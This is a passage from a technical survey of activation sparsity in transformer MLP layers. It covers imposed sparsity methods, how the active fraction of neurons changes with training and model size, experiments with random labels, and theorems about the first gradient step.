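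Using latent sparsity can make a model worse, however. When Lomeli and colleagues switched their model to ReLU, its loss jumped, which shows that the small negative outputs had been affecting its predictions. The loss recovered quickly but ended up no better than that of a model trained with ReLU throughout. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points, though they point out that the extra training may have caused some of the drop. To check this, they gave Llama 7B the same kind of extra training with different activation functions and tested it on MMLU, a broad exam with four answers per question. It scored about 35% with SiLU or ReLU and 36% with GELU.

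They also replaced ReLU(z) with ReLU(z − 1) in Llama, which sets every neuron with a pre-activation below 1 to zero, about 95% of all neurons. The extra zeros are imposed, since neurons with pre-activations between 0 and 1 would otherwise have been active. After further training, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary ReLU.

### Imposed sparsity: how few neurons are enough?

Thresholding activations after training underestimates how sparse a model can be, because the weights cannot adapt as they can when the model is trained with a sparsity limit or penalty.

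#### Keeping only the k largest activations

Li and colleagues trained models they call Top-k Transformers. Each MLP leaves the k largest activations on each token unchanged and sets the rest to zero, both during and after training. With a reasonable choice of k, these models performed about as well as ordinary transformers.

If k is close to a model's usual number of active neurons, such as the 83 per layer in T5-Base, the limit mainly affects tokens that activate unusually many neurons. Parity at such a k would show that the extra active neurons on those tokens are unnecessary for the model's performance.

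The limit also made the Top-k models less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data and to corrupted inputs, and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that sparsity goes together with reliability. But the experiments compare models with and without an imposed limit, so they don't establish that the emergent sparsity of an ordinary transformer makes it more reliable.

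#### Penalising activity

Cetin and colleagues trained gated ReLU models with an L1 penalty, which adds the average size of all MLP activations, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training loss. This discourages activity without fixing the number of active neurons. The penalty pushes every non-zero activation towards zero with equal force, however small it is, and ReLU lets it reach exactly zero.

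Their main model has 1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers and 5,632 neurons in each MLP. These are the results after 30 billion tokens:

| Training | Active neurons per layer | Active fraction | Accuracy on seven tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 100% | 47.1% | 2.240 |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 16.2% | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| ReLU, coefficient 0.00002 | 29 | 0.5% | 46.2% | 2.297 |
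| The same, with dead neurons revived | 29 | 0.5% | 46.6% | 2.298 |
| ReLU, penalty introduced late | 108 | 1.9% | 45.9% | 2.293 |

The mild penalty in the third row cut the number of active neurons by a factor of about 31, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The loss, a more sensitive measure, rose by 0.042, almost three times the difference between SiLU and ReLU without a penalty. Accuracy on these tasks may not reflect such a change. On one of the seven, a common-sense test with five possible answers, the models with and without the penalty both scored about 21%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

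Stronger sparsity penalties soon lowered accuracy. Cetin and colleagues report essentially no drop in task performance up to a coefficient of 0.00003, but their table gives an accuracy of 44.8% at that setting, 1.5 points below the model without a penalty. Models with plain MLPs similarly lost 0.1 points at 0.00002 and 1.9 at 0.00003. At the highest coefficient tested, 0.0001, less than one neuron per layer was active on average.

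Dead neurons don't account for these low numbers. With the mild penalty, over 30% of the neurons were dead, meaning inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens. Cetin and colleagues then trained a version with the gate weights of such neurons partly reset after every step. This almost eliminated dead neurons, but the average number active on a token stayed at 29, so the same amount of activity was spread over more neurons.

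The timing of the penalty also mattered. The model in the last row of the table trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty, and the coefficient then rose over the next 5,000 steps to 0.0003, fifteen times the mild setting. The finished model still had 108 active neurons per layer, more than three times as many as the model trained with the mild penalty from the start. When the penalty was in place from the start, the number of active neurons settled at a low level after about 1,000 steps.

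The average was 29, but activity varied widely between layers and tokens. The first two layers were the least active. Activity then rose to a peak around layer 6 and declined through the rest of the network. Without the penalty, the profile had a similar shape but peaked around layer 13. Both profiles are closer to that of Wild and Anderson's model than to T5's. Under the strongest penalty, activity peaked in the second and last layers.

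Within a layer, the token with the most active neurons often had more than ten times as many as the average token. Activity was lowest on fragments that make the next token easy to predict, such as "doesn" and parts of common web addresses. It was highest on informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", and on the first few tokens of a sequence, where the model has little context. A fixed k would not allow the number of active neurons to vary this much between tokens.

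Models trained with the penalty can reach nearly the same accuracy with about 30 active neurons per layer, at least at this size. An ordinary model may still rely on more than 30 of its 911 active neurons, since the penalty was present throughout training and could have led to quite different weights.

#### Routing to experts

Like *MoEfication*, mixture-of-experts models impose sparsity by routing each token to a few experts, but their experts and router are part of the model from the start. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe this routing as a group form of activation sparsity. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router selects 8 of 128 experts, so at most 6.25% of a layer's neurons can be active on a token.

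The selected experts use smooth activation functions, so measuring sparsity inside them again requires a threshold. Szatkowski and colleagues thresholded the activations in this model's experts and found critical sparsities comparable to those of ordinary models, with some experts far above the average for their layer. If half the activations in the selected experts were dispensable, about 3% of the layer's neurons would remain active. T5-Base has about the same active fraction, but most of the reduction here comes from the router, which switches off whole groups of neurons before any of them computes its pre-activation. The designers fixed the fraction it leaves on, 6.25%, in advance.

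## How the active fraction changes with training and model size

A ReLU layer's active fraction falls from about half to a few percent during training, and most of the fall happens early. In T5-Base, Li and colleagues found that the fraction reached a low level near the beginning and then stayed fairly stable until the end.

### The early fall

Models with squared ReLU follow the same pattern. In the 7-billion-parameter model of *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, the active fraction fell rapidly towards its final 2–15%. The length of this run is unclear because the paper's graph shows 1 trillion tokens but its list of settings shows 209 billion.

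How quickly the active fraction falls matters for the paper's method, which uses hardware that can skip half the multiplications in a layer. The hardware allows at most two non-zero values in every group of four, so the method discards the smallest ones in any group that has more. If neurons were active at random, this would discard about 19% of the non-zero values at an active fraction of 50%, but only about 1% at an active fraction of 10%. The active fraction drops below 10% within a few steps, so the method leaves the first 1,000 steps unrestricted.

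*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) builds on the natural sparsity of squared-ReLU activations, which it puts at more than 90%. Not every squared-ReLU model is that sparse. *BitSparse* measured all 12 MLP layers of the 162-million-parameter Modded-NanoGPT every 300 training steps. The active fraction fell rapidly from about 50% to 18%, which left the activations about 82% sparse. Every measurement used the same 4.2 million tokens of held-out text, so the fall must come from changes in the model. The measurements are too far apart to show what happened within the first 300 steps.

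Dead neurons probably don't explain the early fall in the active fraction, since most of the neurons that went idle in Wild and Anderson's model did so only after the first 8,000 steps. This evidence is indirect because it comes from a different model, but it suggests that neurons first become selective and some die later.

### The slow change that follows

*Sparsing Law* (2024) is the most detailed study of how the active fraction changes after its early drop. Luo and colleagues trained gated models of five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, once with ReLU and once with SiLU, and tracked how many neurons mattered as training went on.

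#### A performance-aware active fraction

To compare the two functions, they needed a measure that also works without exact zeros. They start from each neuron's contribution to the layer's output, n_i, which is its activation multiplied by its output weights. They remove every neuron whose contribution is shorter than a threshold, and compute the resulting error, which they call CETT (cumulative errors of tail truncation):

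$$\text{CETT} = \frac{\left\| \sum_{i \in R} n_i \right\|}{\left\| f(x) \right\|}$$

Here R is the set of removed neurons and f(x) is the layer's full output. In the earlier eight-neuron example, a threshold of 0.15 gives a CETT of 8%. Unlike a threshold on activations, this rule would keep neuron 7 if its output weights were (10, 0), because its contribution would then have length 1.00.

Luo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each layer so that all layers have the same CETT. They then search for the CETT at which perplexity rises by 1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a rise of about 0.01 in the loss. The share of neurons kept at that CETT is the performance-aware active fraction.

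They chose a 1% rise in perplexity because it lowered reading comprehension accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points, compared with 2.2 points for a 5% rise.

In the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, this measure was 61% lower than the share of non-zero outputs, so 7% would correspond to about 18% of neurons with non-zero outputs. The levels Luo and colleagues report therefore cannot be compared with the 2.7% for T5-Base, but the direction of change over training still can be.

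#### The two formulas

After testing various curves, they settled on one formula for each activation function. D is the number of training tokens in billions, A is the performance-aware active fraction, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each model:

$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(D) = \exp(-cD^{\alpha} + b) + A_0$$

$$A_{\text{SiLU}}(D) = -\frac{c}{D^{\alpha}} + A_0$$

Both c and α are positive, so as D grows, the first term in each formula shrinks towards zero and A approaches the limit A₀. With more data, A falls towards this limit in ReLU models, which become sparser, and rises towards it in SiLU models, which become denser.

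For the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the fitted constants are α = 1.01, b = −3.49, c = 0.00797 and A₀ = 0.0721. After 100 billion tokens, D^α is 104.7, and multiplying by c gives 0.834. The exponent is then −0.834 − 3.49 = −4.324, and its exponential is 0.0132. Adding the limit gives 0.0853, or an active fraction of 8.5%. The same calculation at other points, with the constants for the SiLU model of the same size, gives these values:

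| Training tokens | ReLU, 0.8 billion parameters | SiLU, 0.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10.0% | 32.6% |
| 100 billion | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| Limit | 7.2% | 38.3% |

The formulas do not describe the early fall in the active fraction. At D = 0, the ReLU formula gives 10.3% for this model, far below the roughly 50% of an untrained layer, and the SiLU formula gives negative values below about 1.5 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues excluded measurements from the warm-up stage, when the learning rate is still rising, because sparsity fluctuated too much then.

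The steady decline from 10.3% to 7.2% is also compatible with the flat stretch in T5. It is a drop by a factor of 1.4, while T5-Base fell from 50% to 2.7%, a factor of more than 18. Li and colleagues plotted their results on a logarithmic scale, where the smaller change would look almost level.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the active fraction took much longer to settle than the loss. They infer that neurons keep specialising when the loss has nearly stopped improving, and suggest using the active fraction to monitor this.

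#### Why ReLU and SiLU differ

Luo and colleagues don't explain why the active fraction moves in opposite directions with the two activation functions. They set the permitted CETT from a run's last five checkpoints and applied it to all the earlier ones, so a change in the measure is not the reason.

The gradients may explain this. A ReLU neuron gets a gradient from a token only if it is active on that token, so the token can push an active neuron towards zero but can't directly switch on an inactive one. With SiLU, training can also adjust the small outputs below zero. These outputs accounted for nearly all of SiLU's advantage in the experiments of Lomeli and colleagues. If training gradually puts more useful information into them, fewer can be dropped without harm by the end. No experiment has tracked these outputs over training to check this.

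#### How well the law has been tested

As a test, Luo and colleagues trained a larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters, on nearly 800 billion tokens. Its active fraction followed the same kind of curve, with a limit of 6.5%. But they fitted new constants to this model instead of predicting its curve from the smaller ones, and the constants vary widely between models, with the exponent α rising from 0.10 in the smallest ReLU model to 1.53 in the largest. The test supports the shape of the curve and the approximate limit, but it doesn't show that the results from small models can be used to predict how fast a large one will approach its limit.

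Luo and colleagues warn that the active fraction and the form of the law may depend on the text used for measurement. They did not study how the mix of training data affects sparsity. The newer measurements in *BitSparse* and *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* are of exact zeros, and neither paper repeats the fit.

### Depth and width in T5

Li and colleagues found that larger versions of the standard T5 model tended to be sparser. Because these versions differ in several dimensions at once, the researchers also ran two sets of controlled experiments on a standard T5 model, changing only the number of layers in one and only the number of neurons in each MLP in the other.

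Li and colleagues describe deeper models as "arguably sparser". In the encoder of the 32-layer model, many of the middle layers had active fractions below 1%, while every encoder layer of the shallower models stayed above 1%. The decoder results were similar.

A deeper model can have a lower active fraction per layer and still have nearly as many active neurons in total. For example, a 12-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer and an active fraction of 3% would have about 1,100 active neurons per token. A 32-layer model with the same number of neurons per layer and an active fraction of 1% would have about 980.

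The width experiments are the ones in which the active fraction fell while the number of active neurons rose. A hypothetical pair of layers shows what this says about the extra neurons:

| Hypothetical layer | Neurons | Active fraction | Active neurons per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3,072 | 3% | 92 |
| Wide | 12,288 | 1.5% | 184 |

In the T5 results, the wider layer uses more neurons per token, but a smaller share of its neurons. This rules out both a fixed number of active neurons per token, which would give the wide layer 92 active neurons (0.75%), and a fixed activation rate per neuron, which would give it 369 (3%).

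### Parameter count and shape

Luo and colleagues found almost no effect of size when they made models wider and deeper together. They kept the width-to-depth ratio, which is the length of the layer's input vector divided by the number of layers, between 48 and 56. Each MLP had 2.5 times as many neurons as its input had entries. These are the limits that their formulas give for each model:

| Parameters | ReLU | SiLU |
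|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 38.2% |
| 2.4 billion | 6.5% | Not trained |

As model size increased from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, ReLU models became slightly denser and SiLU models slightly sparser. The ReLU trend reversed at 2.4 billion parameters, so the earlier rise is weak evidence that density increases with size.

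On four sets of training text, models of different sizes also had similar distributions of how often their neurons were active, except in the first and last layers. When Luo and colleagues compared 71,549 vocabulary tokens across the models, most tokens activated close to the same average fraction of neurons in each one.

They also report that smaller models approach their limits faster. They explain this by treating specialisation as sorting neurons into groups, since the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of neurons. For example, there are 6 ways to choose half of 4 neurons and 70 ways to choose half of 8. However, training does not try every possible grouping, so specialisation need not take longer to settle when there are more of them.

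The fitted constants suggest that larger ReLU models approach their limiting active fraction more slowly in large part because they have had fewer tokens per parameter. After 100 billion tokens, the smallest model is 0.6 percentage points above its limit and the 2.4-billion-parameter model is 2.6 points above, but the smallest has had about 24 times as many tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, all six ReLU models are between 1.2 and 1.7 points above their limits.

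The active fraction depended more clearly on a model's shape than on its size. Luo and colleagues trained 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU models with nine width-to-depth ratios. The active fraction rose linearly with the ratio up to about 114, so deep, narrow models were sparser than shallow, wide ones. Above that ratio, the active fraction fluctuated around 8%. Very deep, narrow models trained poorly, and the loss was best at ratios between 74 and 282.

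### Critical sparsity in larger models

In modern models with smooth activation functions, the share of activations that can be removed does tend to rise with size. Szatkowski and colleagues measured this as critical sparsity, the largest share of zeros at which a model keeps 99% of its accuracy. The table gives their results for the intermediate vectors of the pretrained Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The last column is the average number of neurons left in each layer at that point:

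| Model | Layers | Width-to-depth ratio | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 26 | 44 | 6,912 | 50.2% | 3,400 |
| Gemma3-4B | 34 | 75 | 10,240 | 58.6% | 4,200 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48 | 80 | 15,360 | 69.5% | 4,700 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 87 | 21,504 | 74.1% | 5,600 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 37 | 4,864 | 46.5% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 55 | 8,960 | 50.5% | 4,400 |
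| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 57 | 11,008 | 71.2% | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 128 | 18,944 | 61.0% | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 107 | 13,824 | 71.7% | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 80 | 27,648 | 65.7% | 9,500 |

In the Gemma models, sparsity rises steadily with size. As in the T5 width experiments, the larger models keep a smaller share of their neurons active but a larger number. Sparsity also rises with size in the three Llama models, though only from 44% to 52%.

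Critical sparsity varies much less regularly with model size in Qwen, where the 3-billion-parameter model has a higher value than the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Qwen's dimensions don't grow in step with its parameter count. The drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters fits the finding that shallow, wide models are denser, since the larger model has fewer layers and more than twice the width-to-depth ratio. But the same rule wrongly predicts that the 32-billion-parameter model is sparser than the 14-billion one, and Gemma's critical sparsity rises even as its width-to-depth ratio doubles. No single dimension in the table accounts for all the results.

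Critical sparsity can also rise without neurons becoming less active. When entries were removed from both the layer's input and its intermediate vector, larger models kept their accuracy at lower values of p, the share of the total activation size that the top-p rule retains. They could therefore lose a larger share of their activation, whether or not its distribution also changed. This may be because larger models often score the correct answer further above the alternatives, so the same disturbance changes fewer answers. Szatkowski and colleagues found that tasks with higher accuracy generally tolerated more sparsity, but with many exceptions.

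They also measured the activations' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they spread over, without setting anything to zero. Relative to the length of the vectors, effective rank fell with model size in both Gemma and Llama. This is evidence that larger models are more redundant, and it doesn't depend on an accuracy cut-off. It isn't direct evidence of sparse neurons, because every neuron in a layer could be active while their activations vary along a few shared directions. The gates, for instance, had effective ranks similar to those of the intermediate vectors, but fewer of their entries could be set to zero without losing too much accuracy.

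### Is a larger model sparser?

Most of the apparent disagreements come from different meanings of "larger". In both the depth experiments on T5 and the shape experiments of Luo and colleagues, models with more layers had a lower active fraction, at least up to a point. Widening only the MLPs lowered the active fraction in T5. In the shape experiments, the active fraction rose when the whole model became wider, but the model also lost layers to keep its parameter count the same, so either change could have caused the rise.

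In both studies of models with smooth activation functions, larger models were sparser, but the size of the effect differed. The active fraction of the SiLU models fell by 2.7 percentage points between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, while Gemma's critical sparsity rose by 24 points between 1 and 27 billion. The SiLU models were measured at a fixed rise in perplexity and Gemma at a fixed loss of accuracy, which could explain some of the difference. The size ranges also barely overlap, so the effect could be stronger in larger models.

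Findings conflict on whether larger ReLU models are sparser. Li and colleagues conclude that larger transformers are sparser, but the ReLU models of Luo and colleagues became slightly denser as they grew to 1.2 billion parameters, and even the 2.4-billion-parameter model had a higher limiting active fraction than the smallest one. The difference might come from the measures, since Li and colleagues count every non-zero output and Luo and colleagues ignore weak ones. It might also come from model shape, which Luo and colleagues held nearly constant. Until someone applies both measures to the same models, it is safest to claim only that adding layers to a T5-like model or widening its MLPs makes it sparser, not that sparsity increases with parameter count in general.

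Comparing separately trained models doesn't isolate the effect of model size on the active fraction. The gated ReLU models of Lomeli and colleagues and of Cetin and colleagues both have 1.5 billion parameters, but their active fractions were 5.2% and 16.2%. Differences in training and architecture can therefore change the active fraction threefold at the same size, which is far more than it changed with parameter count in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

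The models studied are also much smaller than the largest ones. The T5 family reaches 11 billion parameters, and the dense models that Szatkowski and colleagues tested reach 32 billion. The longest training run with a fitted curve used a 2.4-billion-parameter model and about 800 billion tokens. Szatkowski and colleagues expect frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, to become sparser as they grow, but they are extrapolating from three model families, and in one of them sparsity does not rise steadily with size. None of these studies measured a frontier model, and outside researchers can't measure one unless its developer releases the weights or gives access to the activations.

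## Tests of labels, data and overfitting, and the first gradient step

Li and colleagues tested whether the low active fraction of trained ReLU models comes from the training data. They changed the data for their Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, and checked whether the active fraction still fell. They also proved that, in a simplified network, the first training step tends to reduce activations whatever the data.

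### Three explanations based on data

The first explanation for the sparsity is that labels sort the images into meaningful classes, which might let the model represent each image with a few neurons. The second is that natural images are much simpler than their number of pixels suggests, so a compact representation may exist even without useful labels. The third is overfitting, since a model with more than enough capacity to fit its training set may need only a few neurons for each example.

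If the labels, the natural structure of the images or overfitting entirely explained the sparsity, removing that factor should make the activations dense. To remove information from the labels, Li and colleagues replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the labels in ImageNet-21k with random ones. To remove natural structure, they replaced every image with random pixels, which also made the labels uninformative. To make overfitting impossible, they generated random images with random labels throughout training and never repeated an example. They kept the number of training steps the same.

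This table compares the results with those of a ViT trained on the ordinary data:

| Training data | Early layers | Later layers | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | First five sparser | Last seven denser | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels | First four sparser | Last few denser | Below 10% in every layer |
| Endless new random pairs | First four sparser | Fifth to eighth denser | About 10–20% in the fifth to eighth layers |

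The fraction of active neurons fell as the share of random labels rose to 70%. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that neurons fire less often when some labels are randomly changed at every training step, which is relevant to the noise-based explanations in the next section.

### What the experiments rule out

The test with endless random pairs is the most useful because it removes informative labels, natural images and the capacity to fit the data all at once. The active fraction still ended far below the initial 50%, so none of these three factors is necessary for a large fall.

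Data still affects how far the active fraction falls and in which layers. The ordinary ViT had an average active fraction of 6.3%, while the fifth to eighth layers of the ViT trained on endless random pairs had active fractions of 10–20%. All three changes made early layers sparser and some later layers denser.

Training on endless random pairs may also cause sparsity in a way that ordinary training does not. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, the best strategy is to predict the same thing for every image, and switching neurons off is one way to do this. Li and colleagues saw something similar in networks with a single hidden layer, which guessed at chance level on endless random pairs and had almost no active neurons. Some of the sparsity in the ViT experiment could have the same origin, in which case it would be weak evidence about models that are learning something.

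A network's output can also stop depending on its input if the output weights shrink, which leaves neurons active but without effect. This might explain why some of ViT's layers stayed denser, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

Their experiments with small networks also show that the active fraction depends on capacity. They trained networks with 32 to 131,072 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and on a fixed random dataset of the same size. On MNIST, which all the networks could fit, wider networks had lower active fractions. On the random dataset, the active fraction was low in narrow networks, highest around the width where the network began to fit the data, and lower again in wider ones. Both spare capacity and too little capacity to fit the data therefore seem to reduce activity.

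*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) finds that later layers specialise when networks train on random labels, and that this worsens the problem of inactive ReLU neurons. But in Li and colleagues' ViT, fully random labels made the later layers denser than real labels did, so the effect on those layers may depend on the model.

### The first gradient step

Li and colleagues suggest that the sparsity comes from the dynamics of training, and they support this with a theorem about its first step. The theorem concerns a network that ends in a ReLU layer followed by a linear output layer:

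$$f(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\sigma(p_i)$$

Here p_i is the pre-activation of neuron i, v_i contains its output weights and σ is ReLU. With target y, the squared-error loss is ℓ = ½‖f(x) − y‖². If neuron i is active, changing p_i by a small amount changes the output by v_i times that amount. The gradient of the loss with respect to p_i is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = \langle f(x)-y,\;v_i\rangle = p_i\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(p_j)\langle v_j,v_i\rangle - \langle y,v_i\rangle$$

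The angle brackets denote a dot product. Before training, the output weights are random, with an average of zero, and independent of the target and the pre-activations. Different neurons also have independent output weights. Averaged over all the ways of drawing these weights, the last two terms are zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right] = p_i\,\mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2 > 0$$

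Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction to the gradient, so on average it lowers the pre-activation of an active neuron.

For example, take two active neurons with p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 1, a single output and a target of 3. Each output weight is 1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives four equally likely networks:

| v₁ | v₂ | Output | Output minus target | Gradient for p₁ | Gradient for p₂ |
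|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | | 0 | −3 | 2 | 1 |

The average gradients are 2 and 1, as the formula predicts. If training could adjust the pre-activations directly, a step of size 0.1 would lower them to 1.8 and 0.9 on average. The result doesn't hold for every network. In the second row, for example, the first neuron would become more active. But a wide layer has thousands of neurons with different random output weights, so the average is a reasonable guide to the whole layer.

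The expected loss shows why activity is harmful at this stage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \tfrac{1}{2}\|y\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \sigma(p_j)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|v_j\|^2$$

In the example, this is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. An active neuron with random output weights moves the output in a random direction, which increases the squared error on average. The second term has the same form as an L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the activations to the loss. Ordinary training therefore begins as if the loss included this penalty.

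#### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers and language models normally use cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. They turn their outputs into probabilities s, and the loss is low when the correct answer has a high probability. The gradient for an active neuron is then ⟨s − y, v_i⟩.

Li and colleagues prove that its average is also positive. They assume that the output weights have independent distributions with mean zero, that no weight is certain to be zero, and that the target's entries add up to one and don't depend on the weights. The target term again averages to zero, so the positive average comes from the probability term. An active neuron raises the probability of the outputs to which it has positive weights, so those weights count for more in ⟨s, v_i⟩ than the negative ones.

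With one active neuron, two classes and output weights of 1 or −1, the average gradient is 0.38 when the pre-activation is 1 and 0.05 when it is 0.1, so the gradient again shrinks as the activation gets smaller.

#### Other activation functions

The derivation for squared error also works for other activation functions, where the average gradient becomes σ(p_i)σ′(p_i)E‖v_i‖², with σ′ the slope of the function. This predicts which way the pre-activations should move:

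- Sigmoid has positive outputs and a positive slope everywhere, so the step lowers every pre-activation.
- Tanh has outputs with the same sign as the pre-activation, so the step moves pre-activations towards zero from both sides.
- GELU gives a strong downward push for positive pre-activations and a much weaker upward push for slightly negative ones. At a pre-activation of 1, the average gradient is 0.91 times E‖v_i‖², compared with −0.02 times at −0.5.

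Li and colleagues trained BERT with these functions and plotted the pre-activations in one layer. With ReLU, the mean pre-activation became negative. The distributions with sigmoid and GELU resembled the ReLU distribution, but the one with tanh did not, and the tanh model was not sparse. These results fit the formula, although BERT uses cross-entropy and the plots also reflect many training steps after the first.

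### One layer and one step

The theorem covers only a network's last hidden layer at the first update. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, and Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, criticize this limitation and propose explanations based on flat minima, intended to cover deeper layers and later steps.

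The first update already makes the output weights depend on the target. In the two-neuron example, suppose we take one step of size 0.1 on the output weights and hold the pre-activations at 2 and 1. The average output weights move from zero to 0.6 and 0.3, which brings the output closer to the target. For the same target, the average gradients for the pre-activations change from 2 and 1 to −0.4 and −0.2, so gradient descent would now raise both pre-activations.

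This step halves the error, whereas a real network would normally change more slowly. But the example shows why a proof about the first step doesn't automatically apply to the next one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but note that T5's active fraction kept falling for some time.

The reversal requires labels that the network can learn to predict. With an endless supply of random pairs, each new label is independent of the weights, so the output weights cannot learn to predict it. The downward push can therefore last longer, which may be why the small networks ended with almost no active neurons.

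#### Extending the theorem to deeper layers

The restriction to the last layer is easier to remove. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, treat all the layers after a given ReLU layer as a single matrix of output weights. This works because, for a fixed input, each later ReLU either passes a value on or replaces it with zero. The paper proves that the average gradient for an active pre-activation is still positive under squared error. For cross-entropy, the proof relies on an approximation that is accurate when the network's outputs are small.

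Their proof shows that the cross terms, the averages of ⟨v_i, v_j⟩, are not negative, which allows other active neurons to strengthen the push. With the usual symmetric initialisation, these averages are zero. Reversing the signs of all the input weights of a later neuron switches it between active and inactive but leaves the product of any two of those weights unchanged, so knowing that the neuron is active doesn't make its weights correlated. The average gradient under squared error is again p_i times E‖v_i‖², where v_i now describes the effect of neuron i through all later layers.

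Shvetsov and colleagues argue informally that this early push has a lasting effect, because gradients are largest at the start of training and the resulting shift in the weights persists. Their theorems, like Li and colleagues', strictly apply only at initialisation.

### From smaller activations to exact zeros

The average push is proportional to p_i, so it shrinks as the neuron's activation approaches zero. If training adjusted each pre-activation separately, the value of 2 in the example would become 1.8, then 1.62, and so on, without ever reaching zero. The theorem by itself therefore explains why activations get smaller, but not why the active fraction falls.

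#### The effect of the target on individual neurons

A gradient term that cancels in the average can still push individual neurons below zero. This term, −⟨y, v_i⟩, comes from the target and doesn't depend on the size of the activation. In the example, it is 3 for a neuron with an output weight of −1, however small the neuron's pre-activation is, and −3 for a neuron with an output weight of 1. The term dominates the gradient when the network's output is close to zero.

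Studies of networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights describe this process in detail. In the classification setting of *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), the set of examples that activate a neuron contributing to the positive class can only gain positive examples and lose negative ones early in training. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (2022) proves that when all inputs are at right angles to one another, neurons also switch off on examples with the opposite label. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023), where inputs are correlated, initially active neurons with negative output weights become inactive on every training input, and those with positive output weights become active on every one.

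These results explain exact zeros but not a fall in the active fraction to a few percent. With two equally common classes, a neuron that is active on all examples of one class and none of the other is active on 50% of examples. If half the neurons are active on every input and the other half on none, the average activity is also 50%.

#### Weights shared between inputs

A neuron uses the same input weights for every token or image, so an update that lowers its pre-activation on one input can also lower it on others. Li and colleagues' theorem does not include this effect, but it follows from the update rule. For input x, gradient descent with step size η changes the weights k_i by −ηg x, where g is the gradient for the pre-activation. On another input x′, the pre-activation changes by

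$$-\eta\,g\,\langle x,x'\rangle$$

Suppose a neuron has k = (1, −1), no bias and E‖v‖² = 1. Its pre-activation is 2 on x = (3, 1) and 0.1 on x′ = (1.1, 1), so the average gradients are 2 and 0.1. With a step size of 0.05, the update from x changes k to (0.7, −1.1). The pre-activation falls to 1.0 on x and to −0.33 on x′, so the neuron becomes inactive on x′. The update from x′ alone would have lowered the pre-activation on x′ only from 0.1 to 0.089. Once the neuron is inactive on x′, only updates from other inputs can reactivate it there.

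The effect depends on how the inputs are distributed. If x and x′ point in roughly opposite directions, the same update raises the pre-activation on x′. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions around zero, the average update only makes k_i shorter, which shrinks every pre-activation without changing its sign, so the active fraction stays at 50%. The fraction falls only if the inputs share a common direction, so that many updates lower the neuron's pre-activations together. A bias has a similar effect because its input is always 1.

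There is indirect evidence that something like this happens in transformers. Li and colleagues saw average pre-activations become negative in BERT. Since a neuron's average pre-activation equals its response to the average input plus its bias, this must involve a non-zero average input, a negative bias or both.

An L2 penalty, whose push weakens near zero, can also lower the active fraction of a real transformer. Li and colleagues added penalties of different strengths to ViT training on ImageNet-1k. The active fraction fell from 5.67% without a penalty to 3.08% with the strongest one, while accuracy fell only from 74.85% to 74.49%. However, this penalty applied throughout training, whereas the theorem guarantees a similar push only at the first step.

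#### Evidence for negative weight drift

Shvetsov and colleagues base their explanation on shared weights. The inputs to a layer that follows a ReLU are never negative, so a positive average gradient for a pre-activation lowers the weights that feed into it, which makes later pre-activations more negative. When they trained a five-layer network on random inputs and targets, the average weight became negative in the later layers but not in the first, whose inputs had not passed through an activation function.

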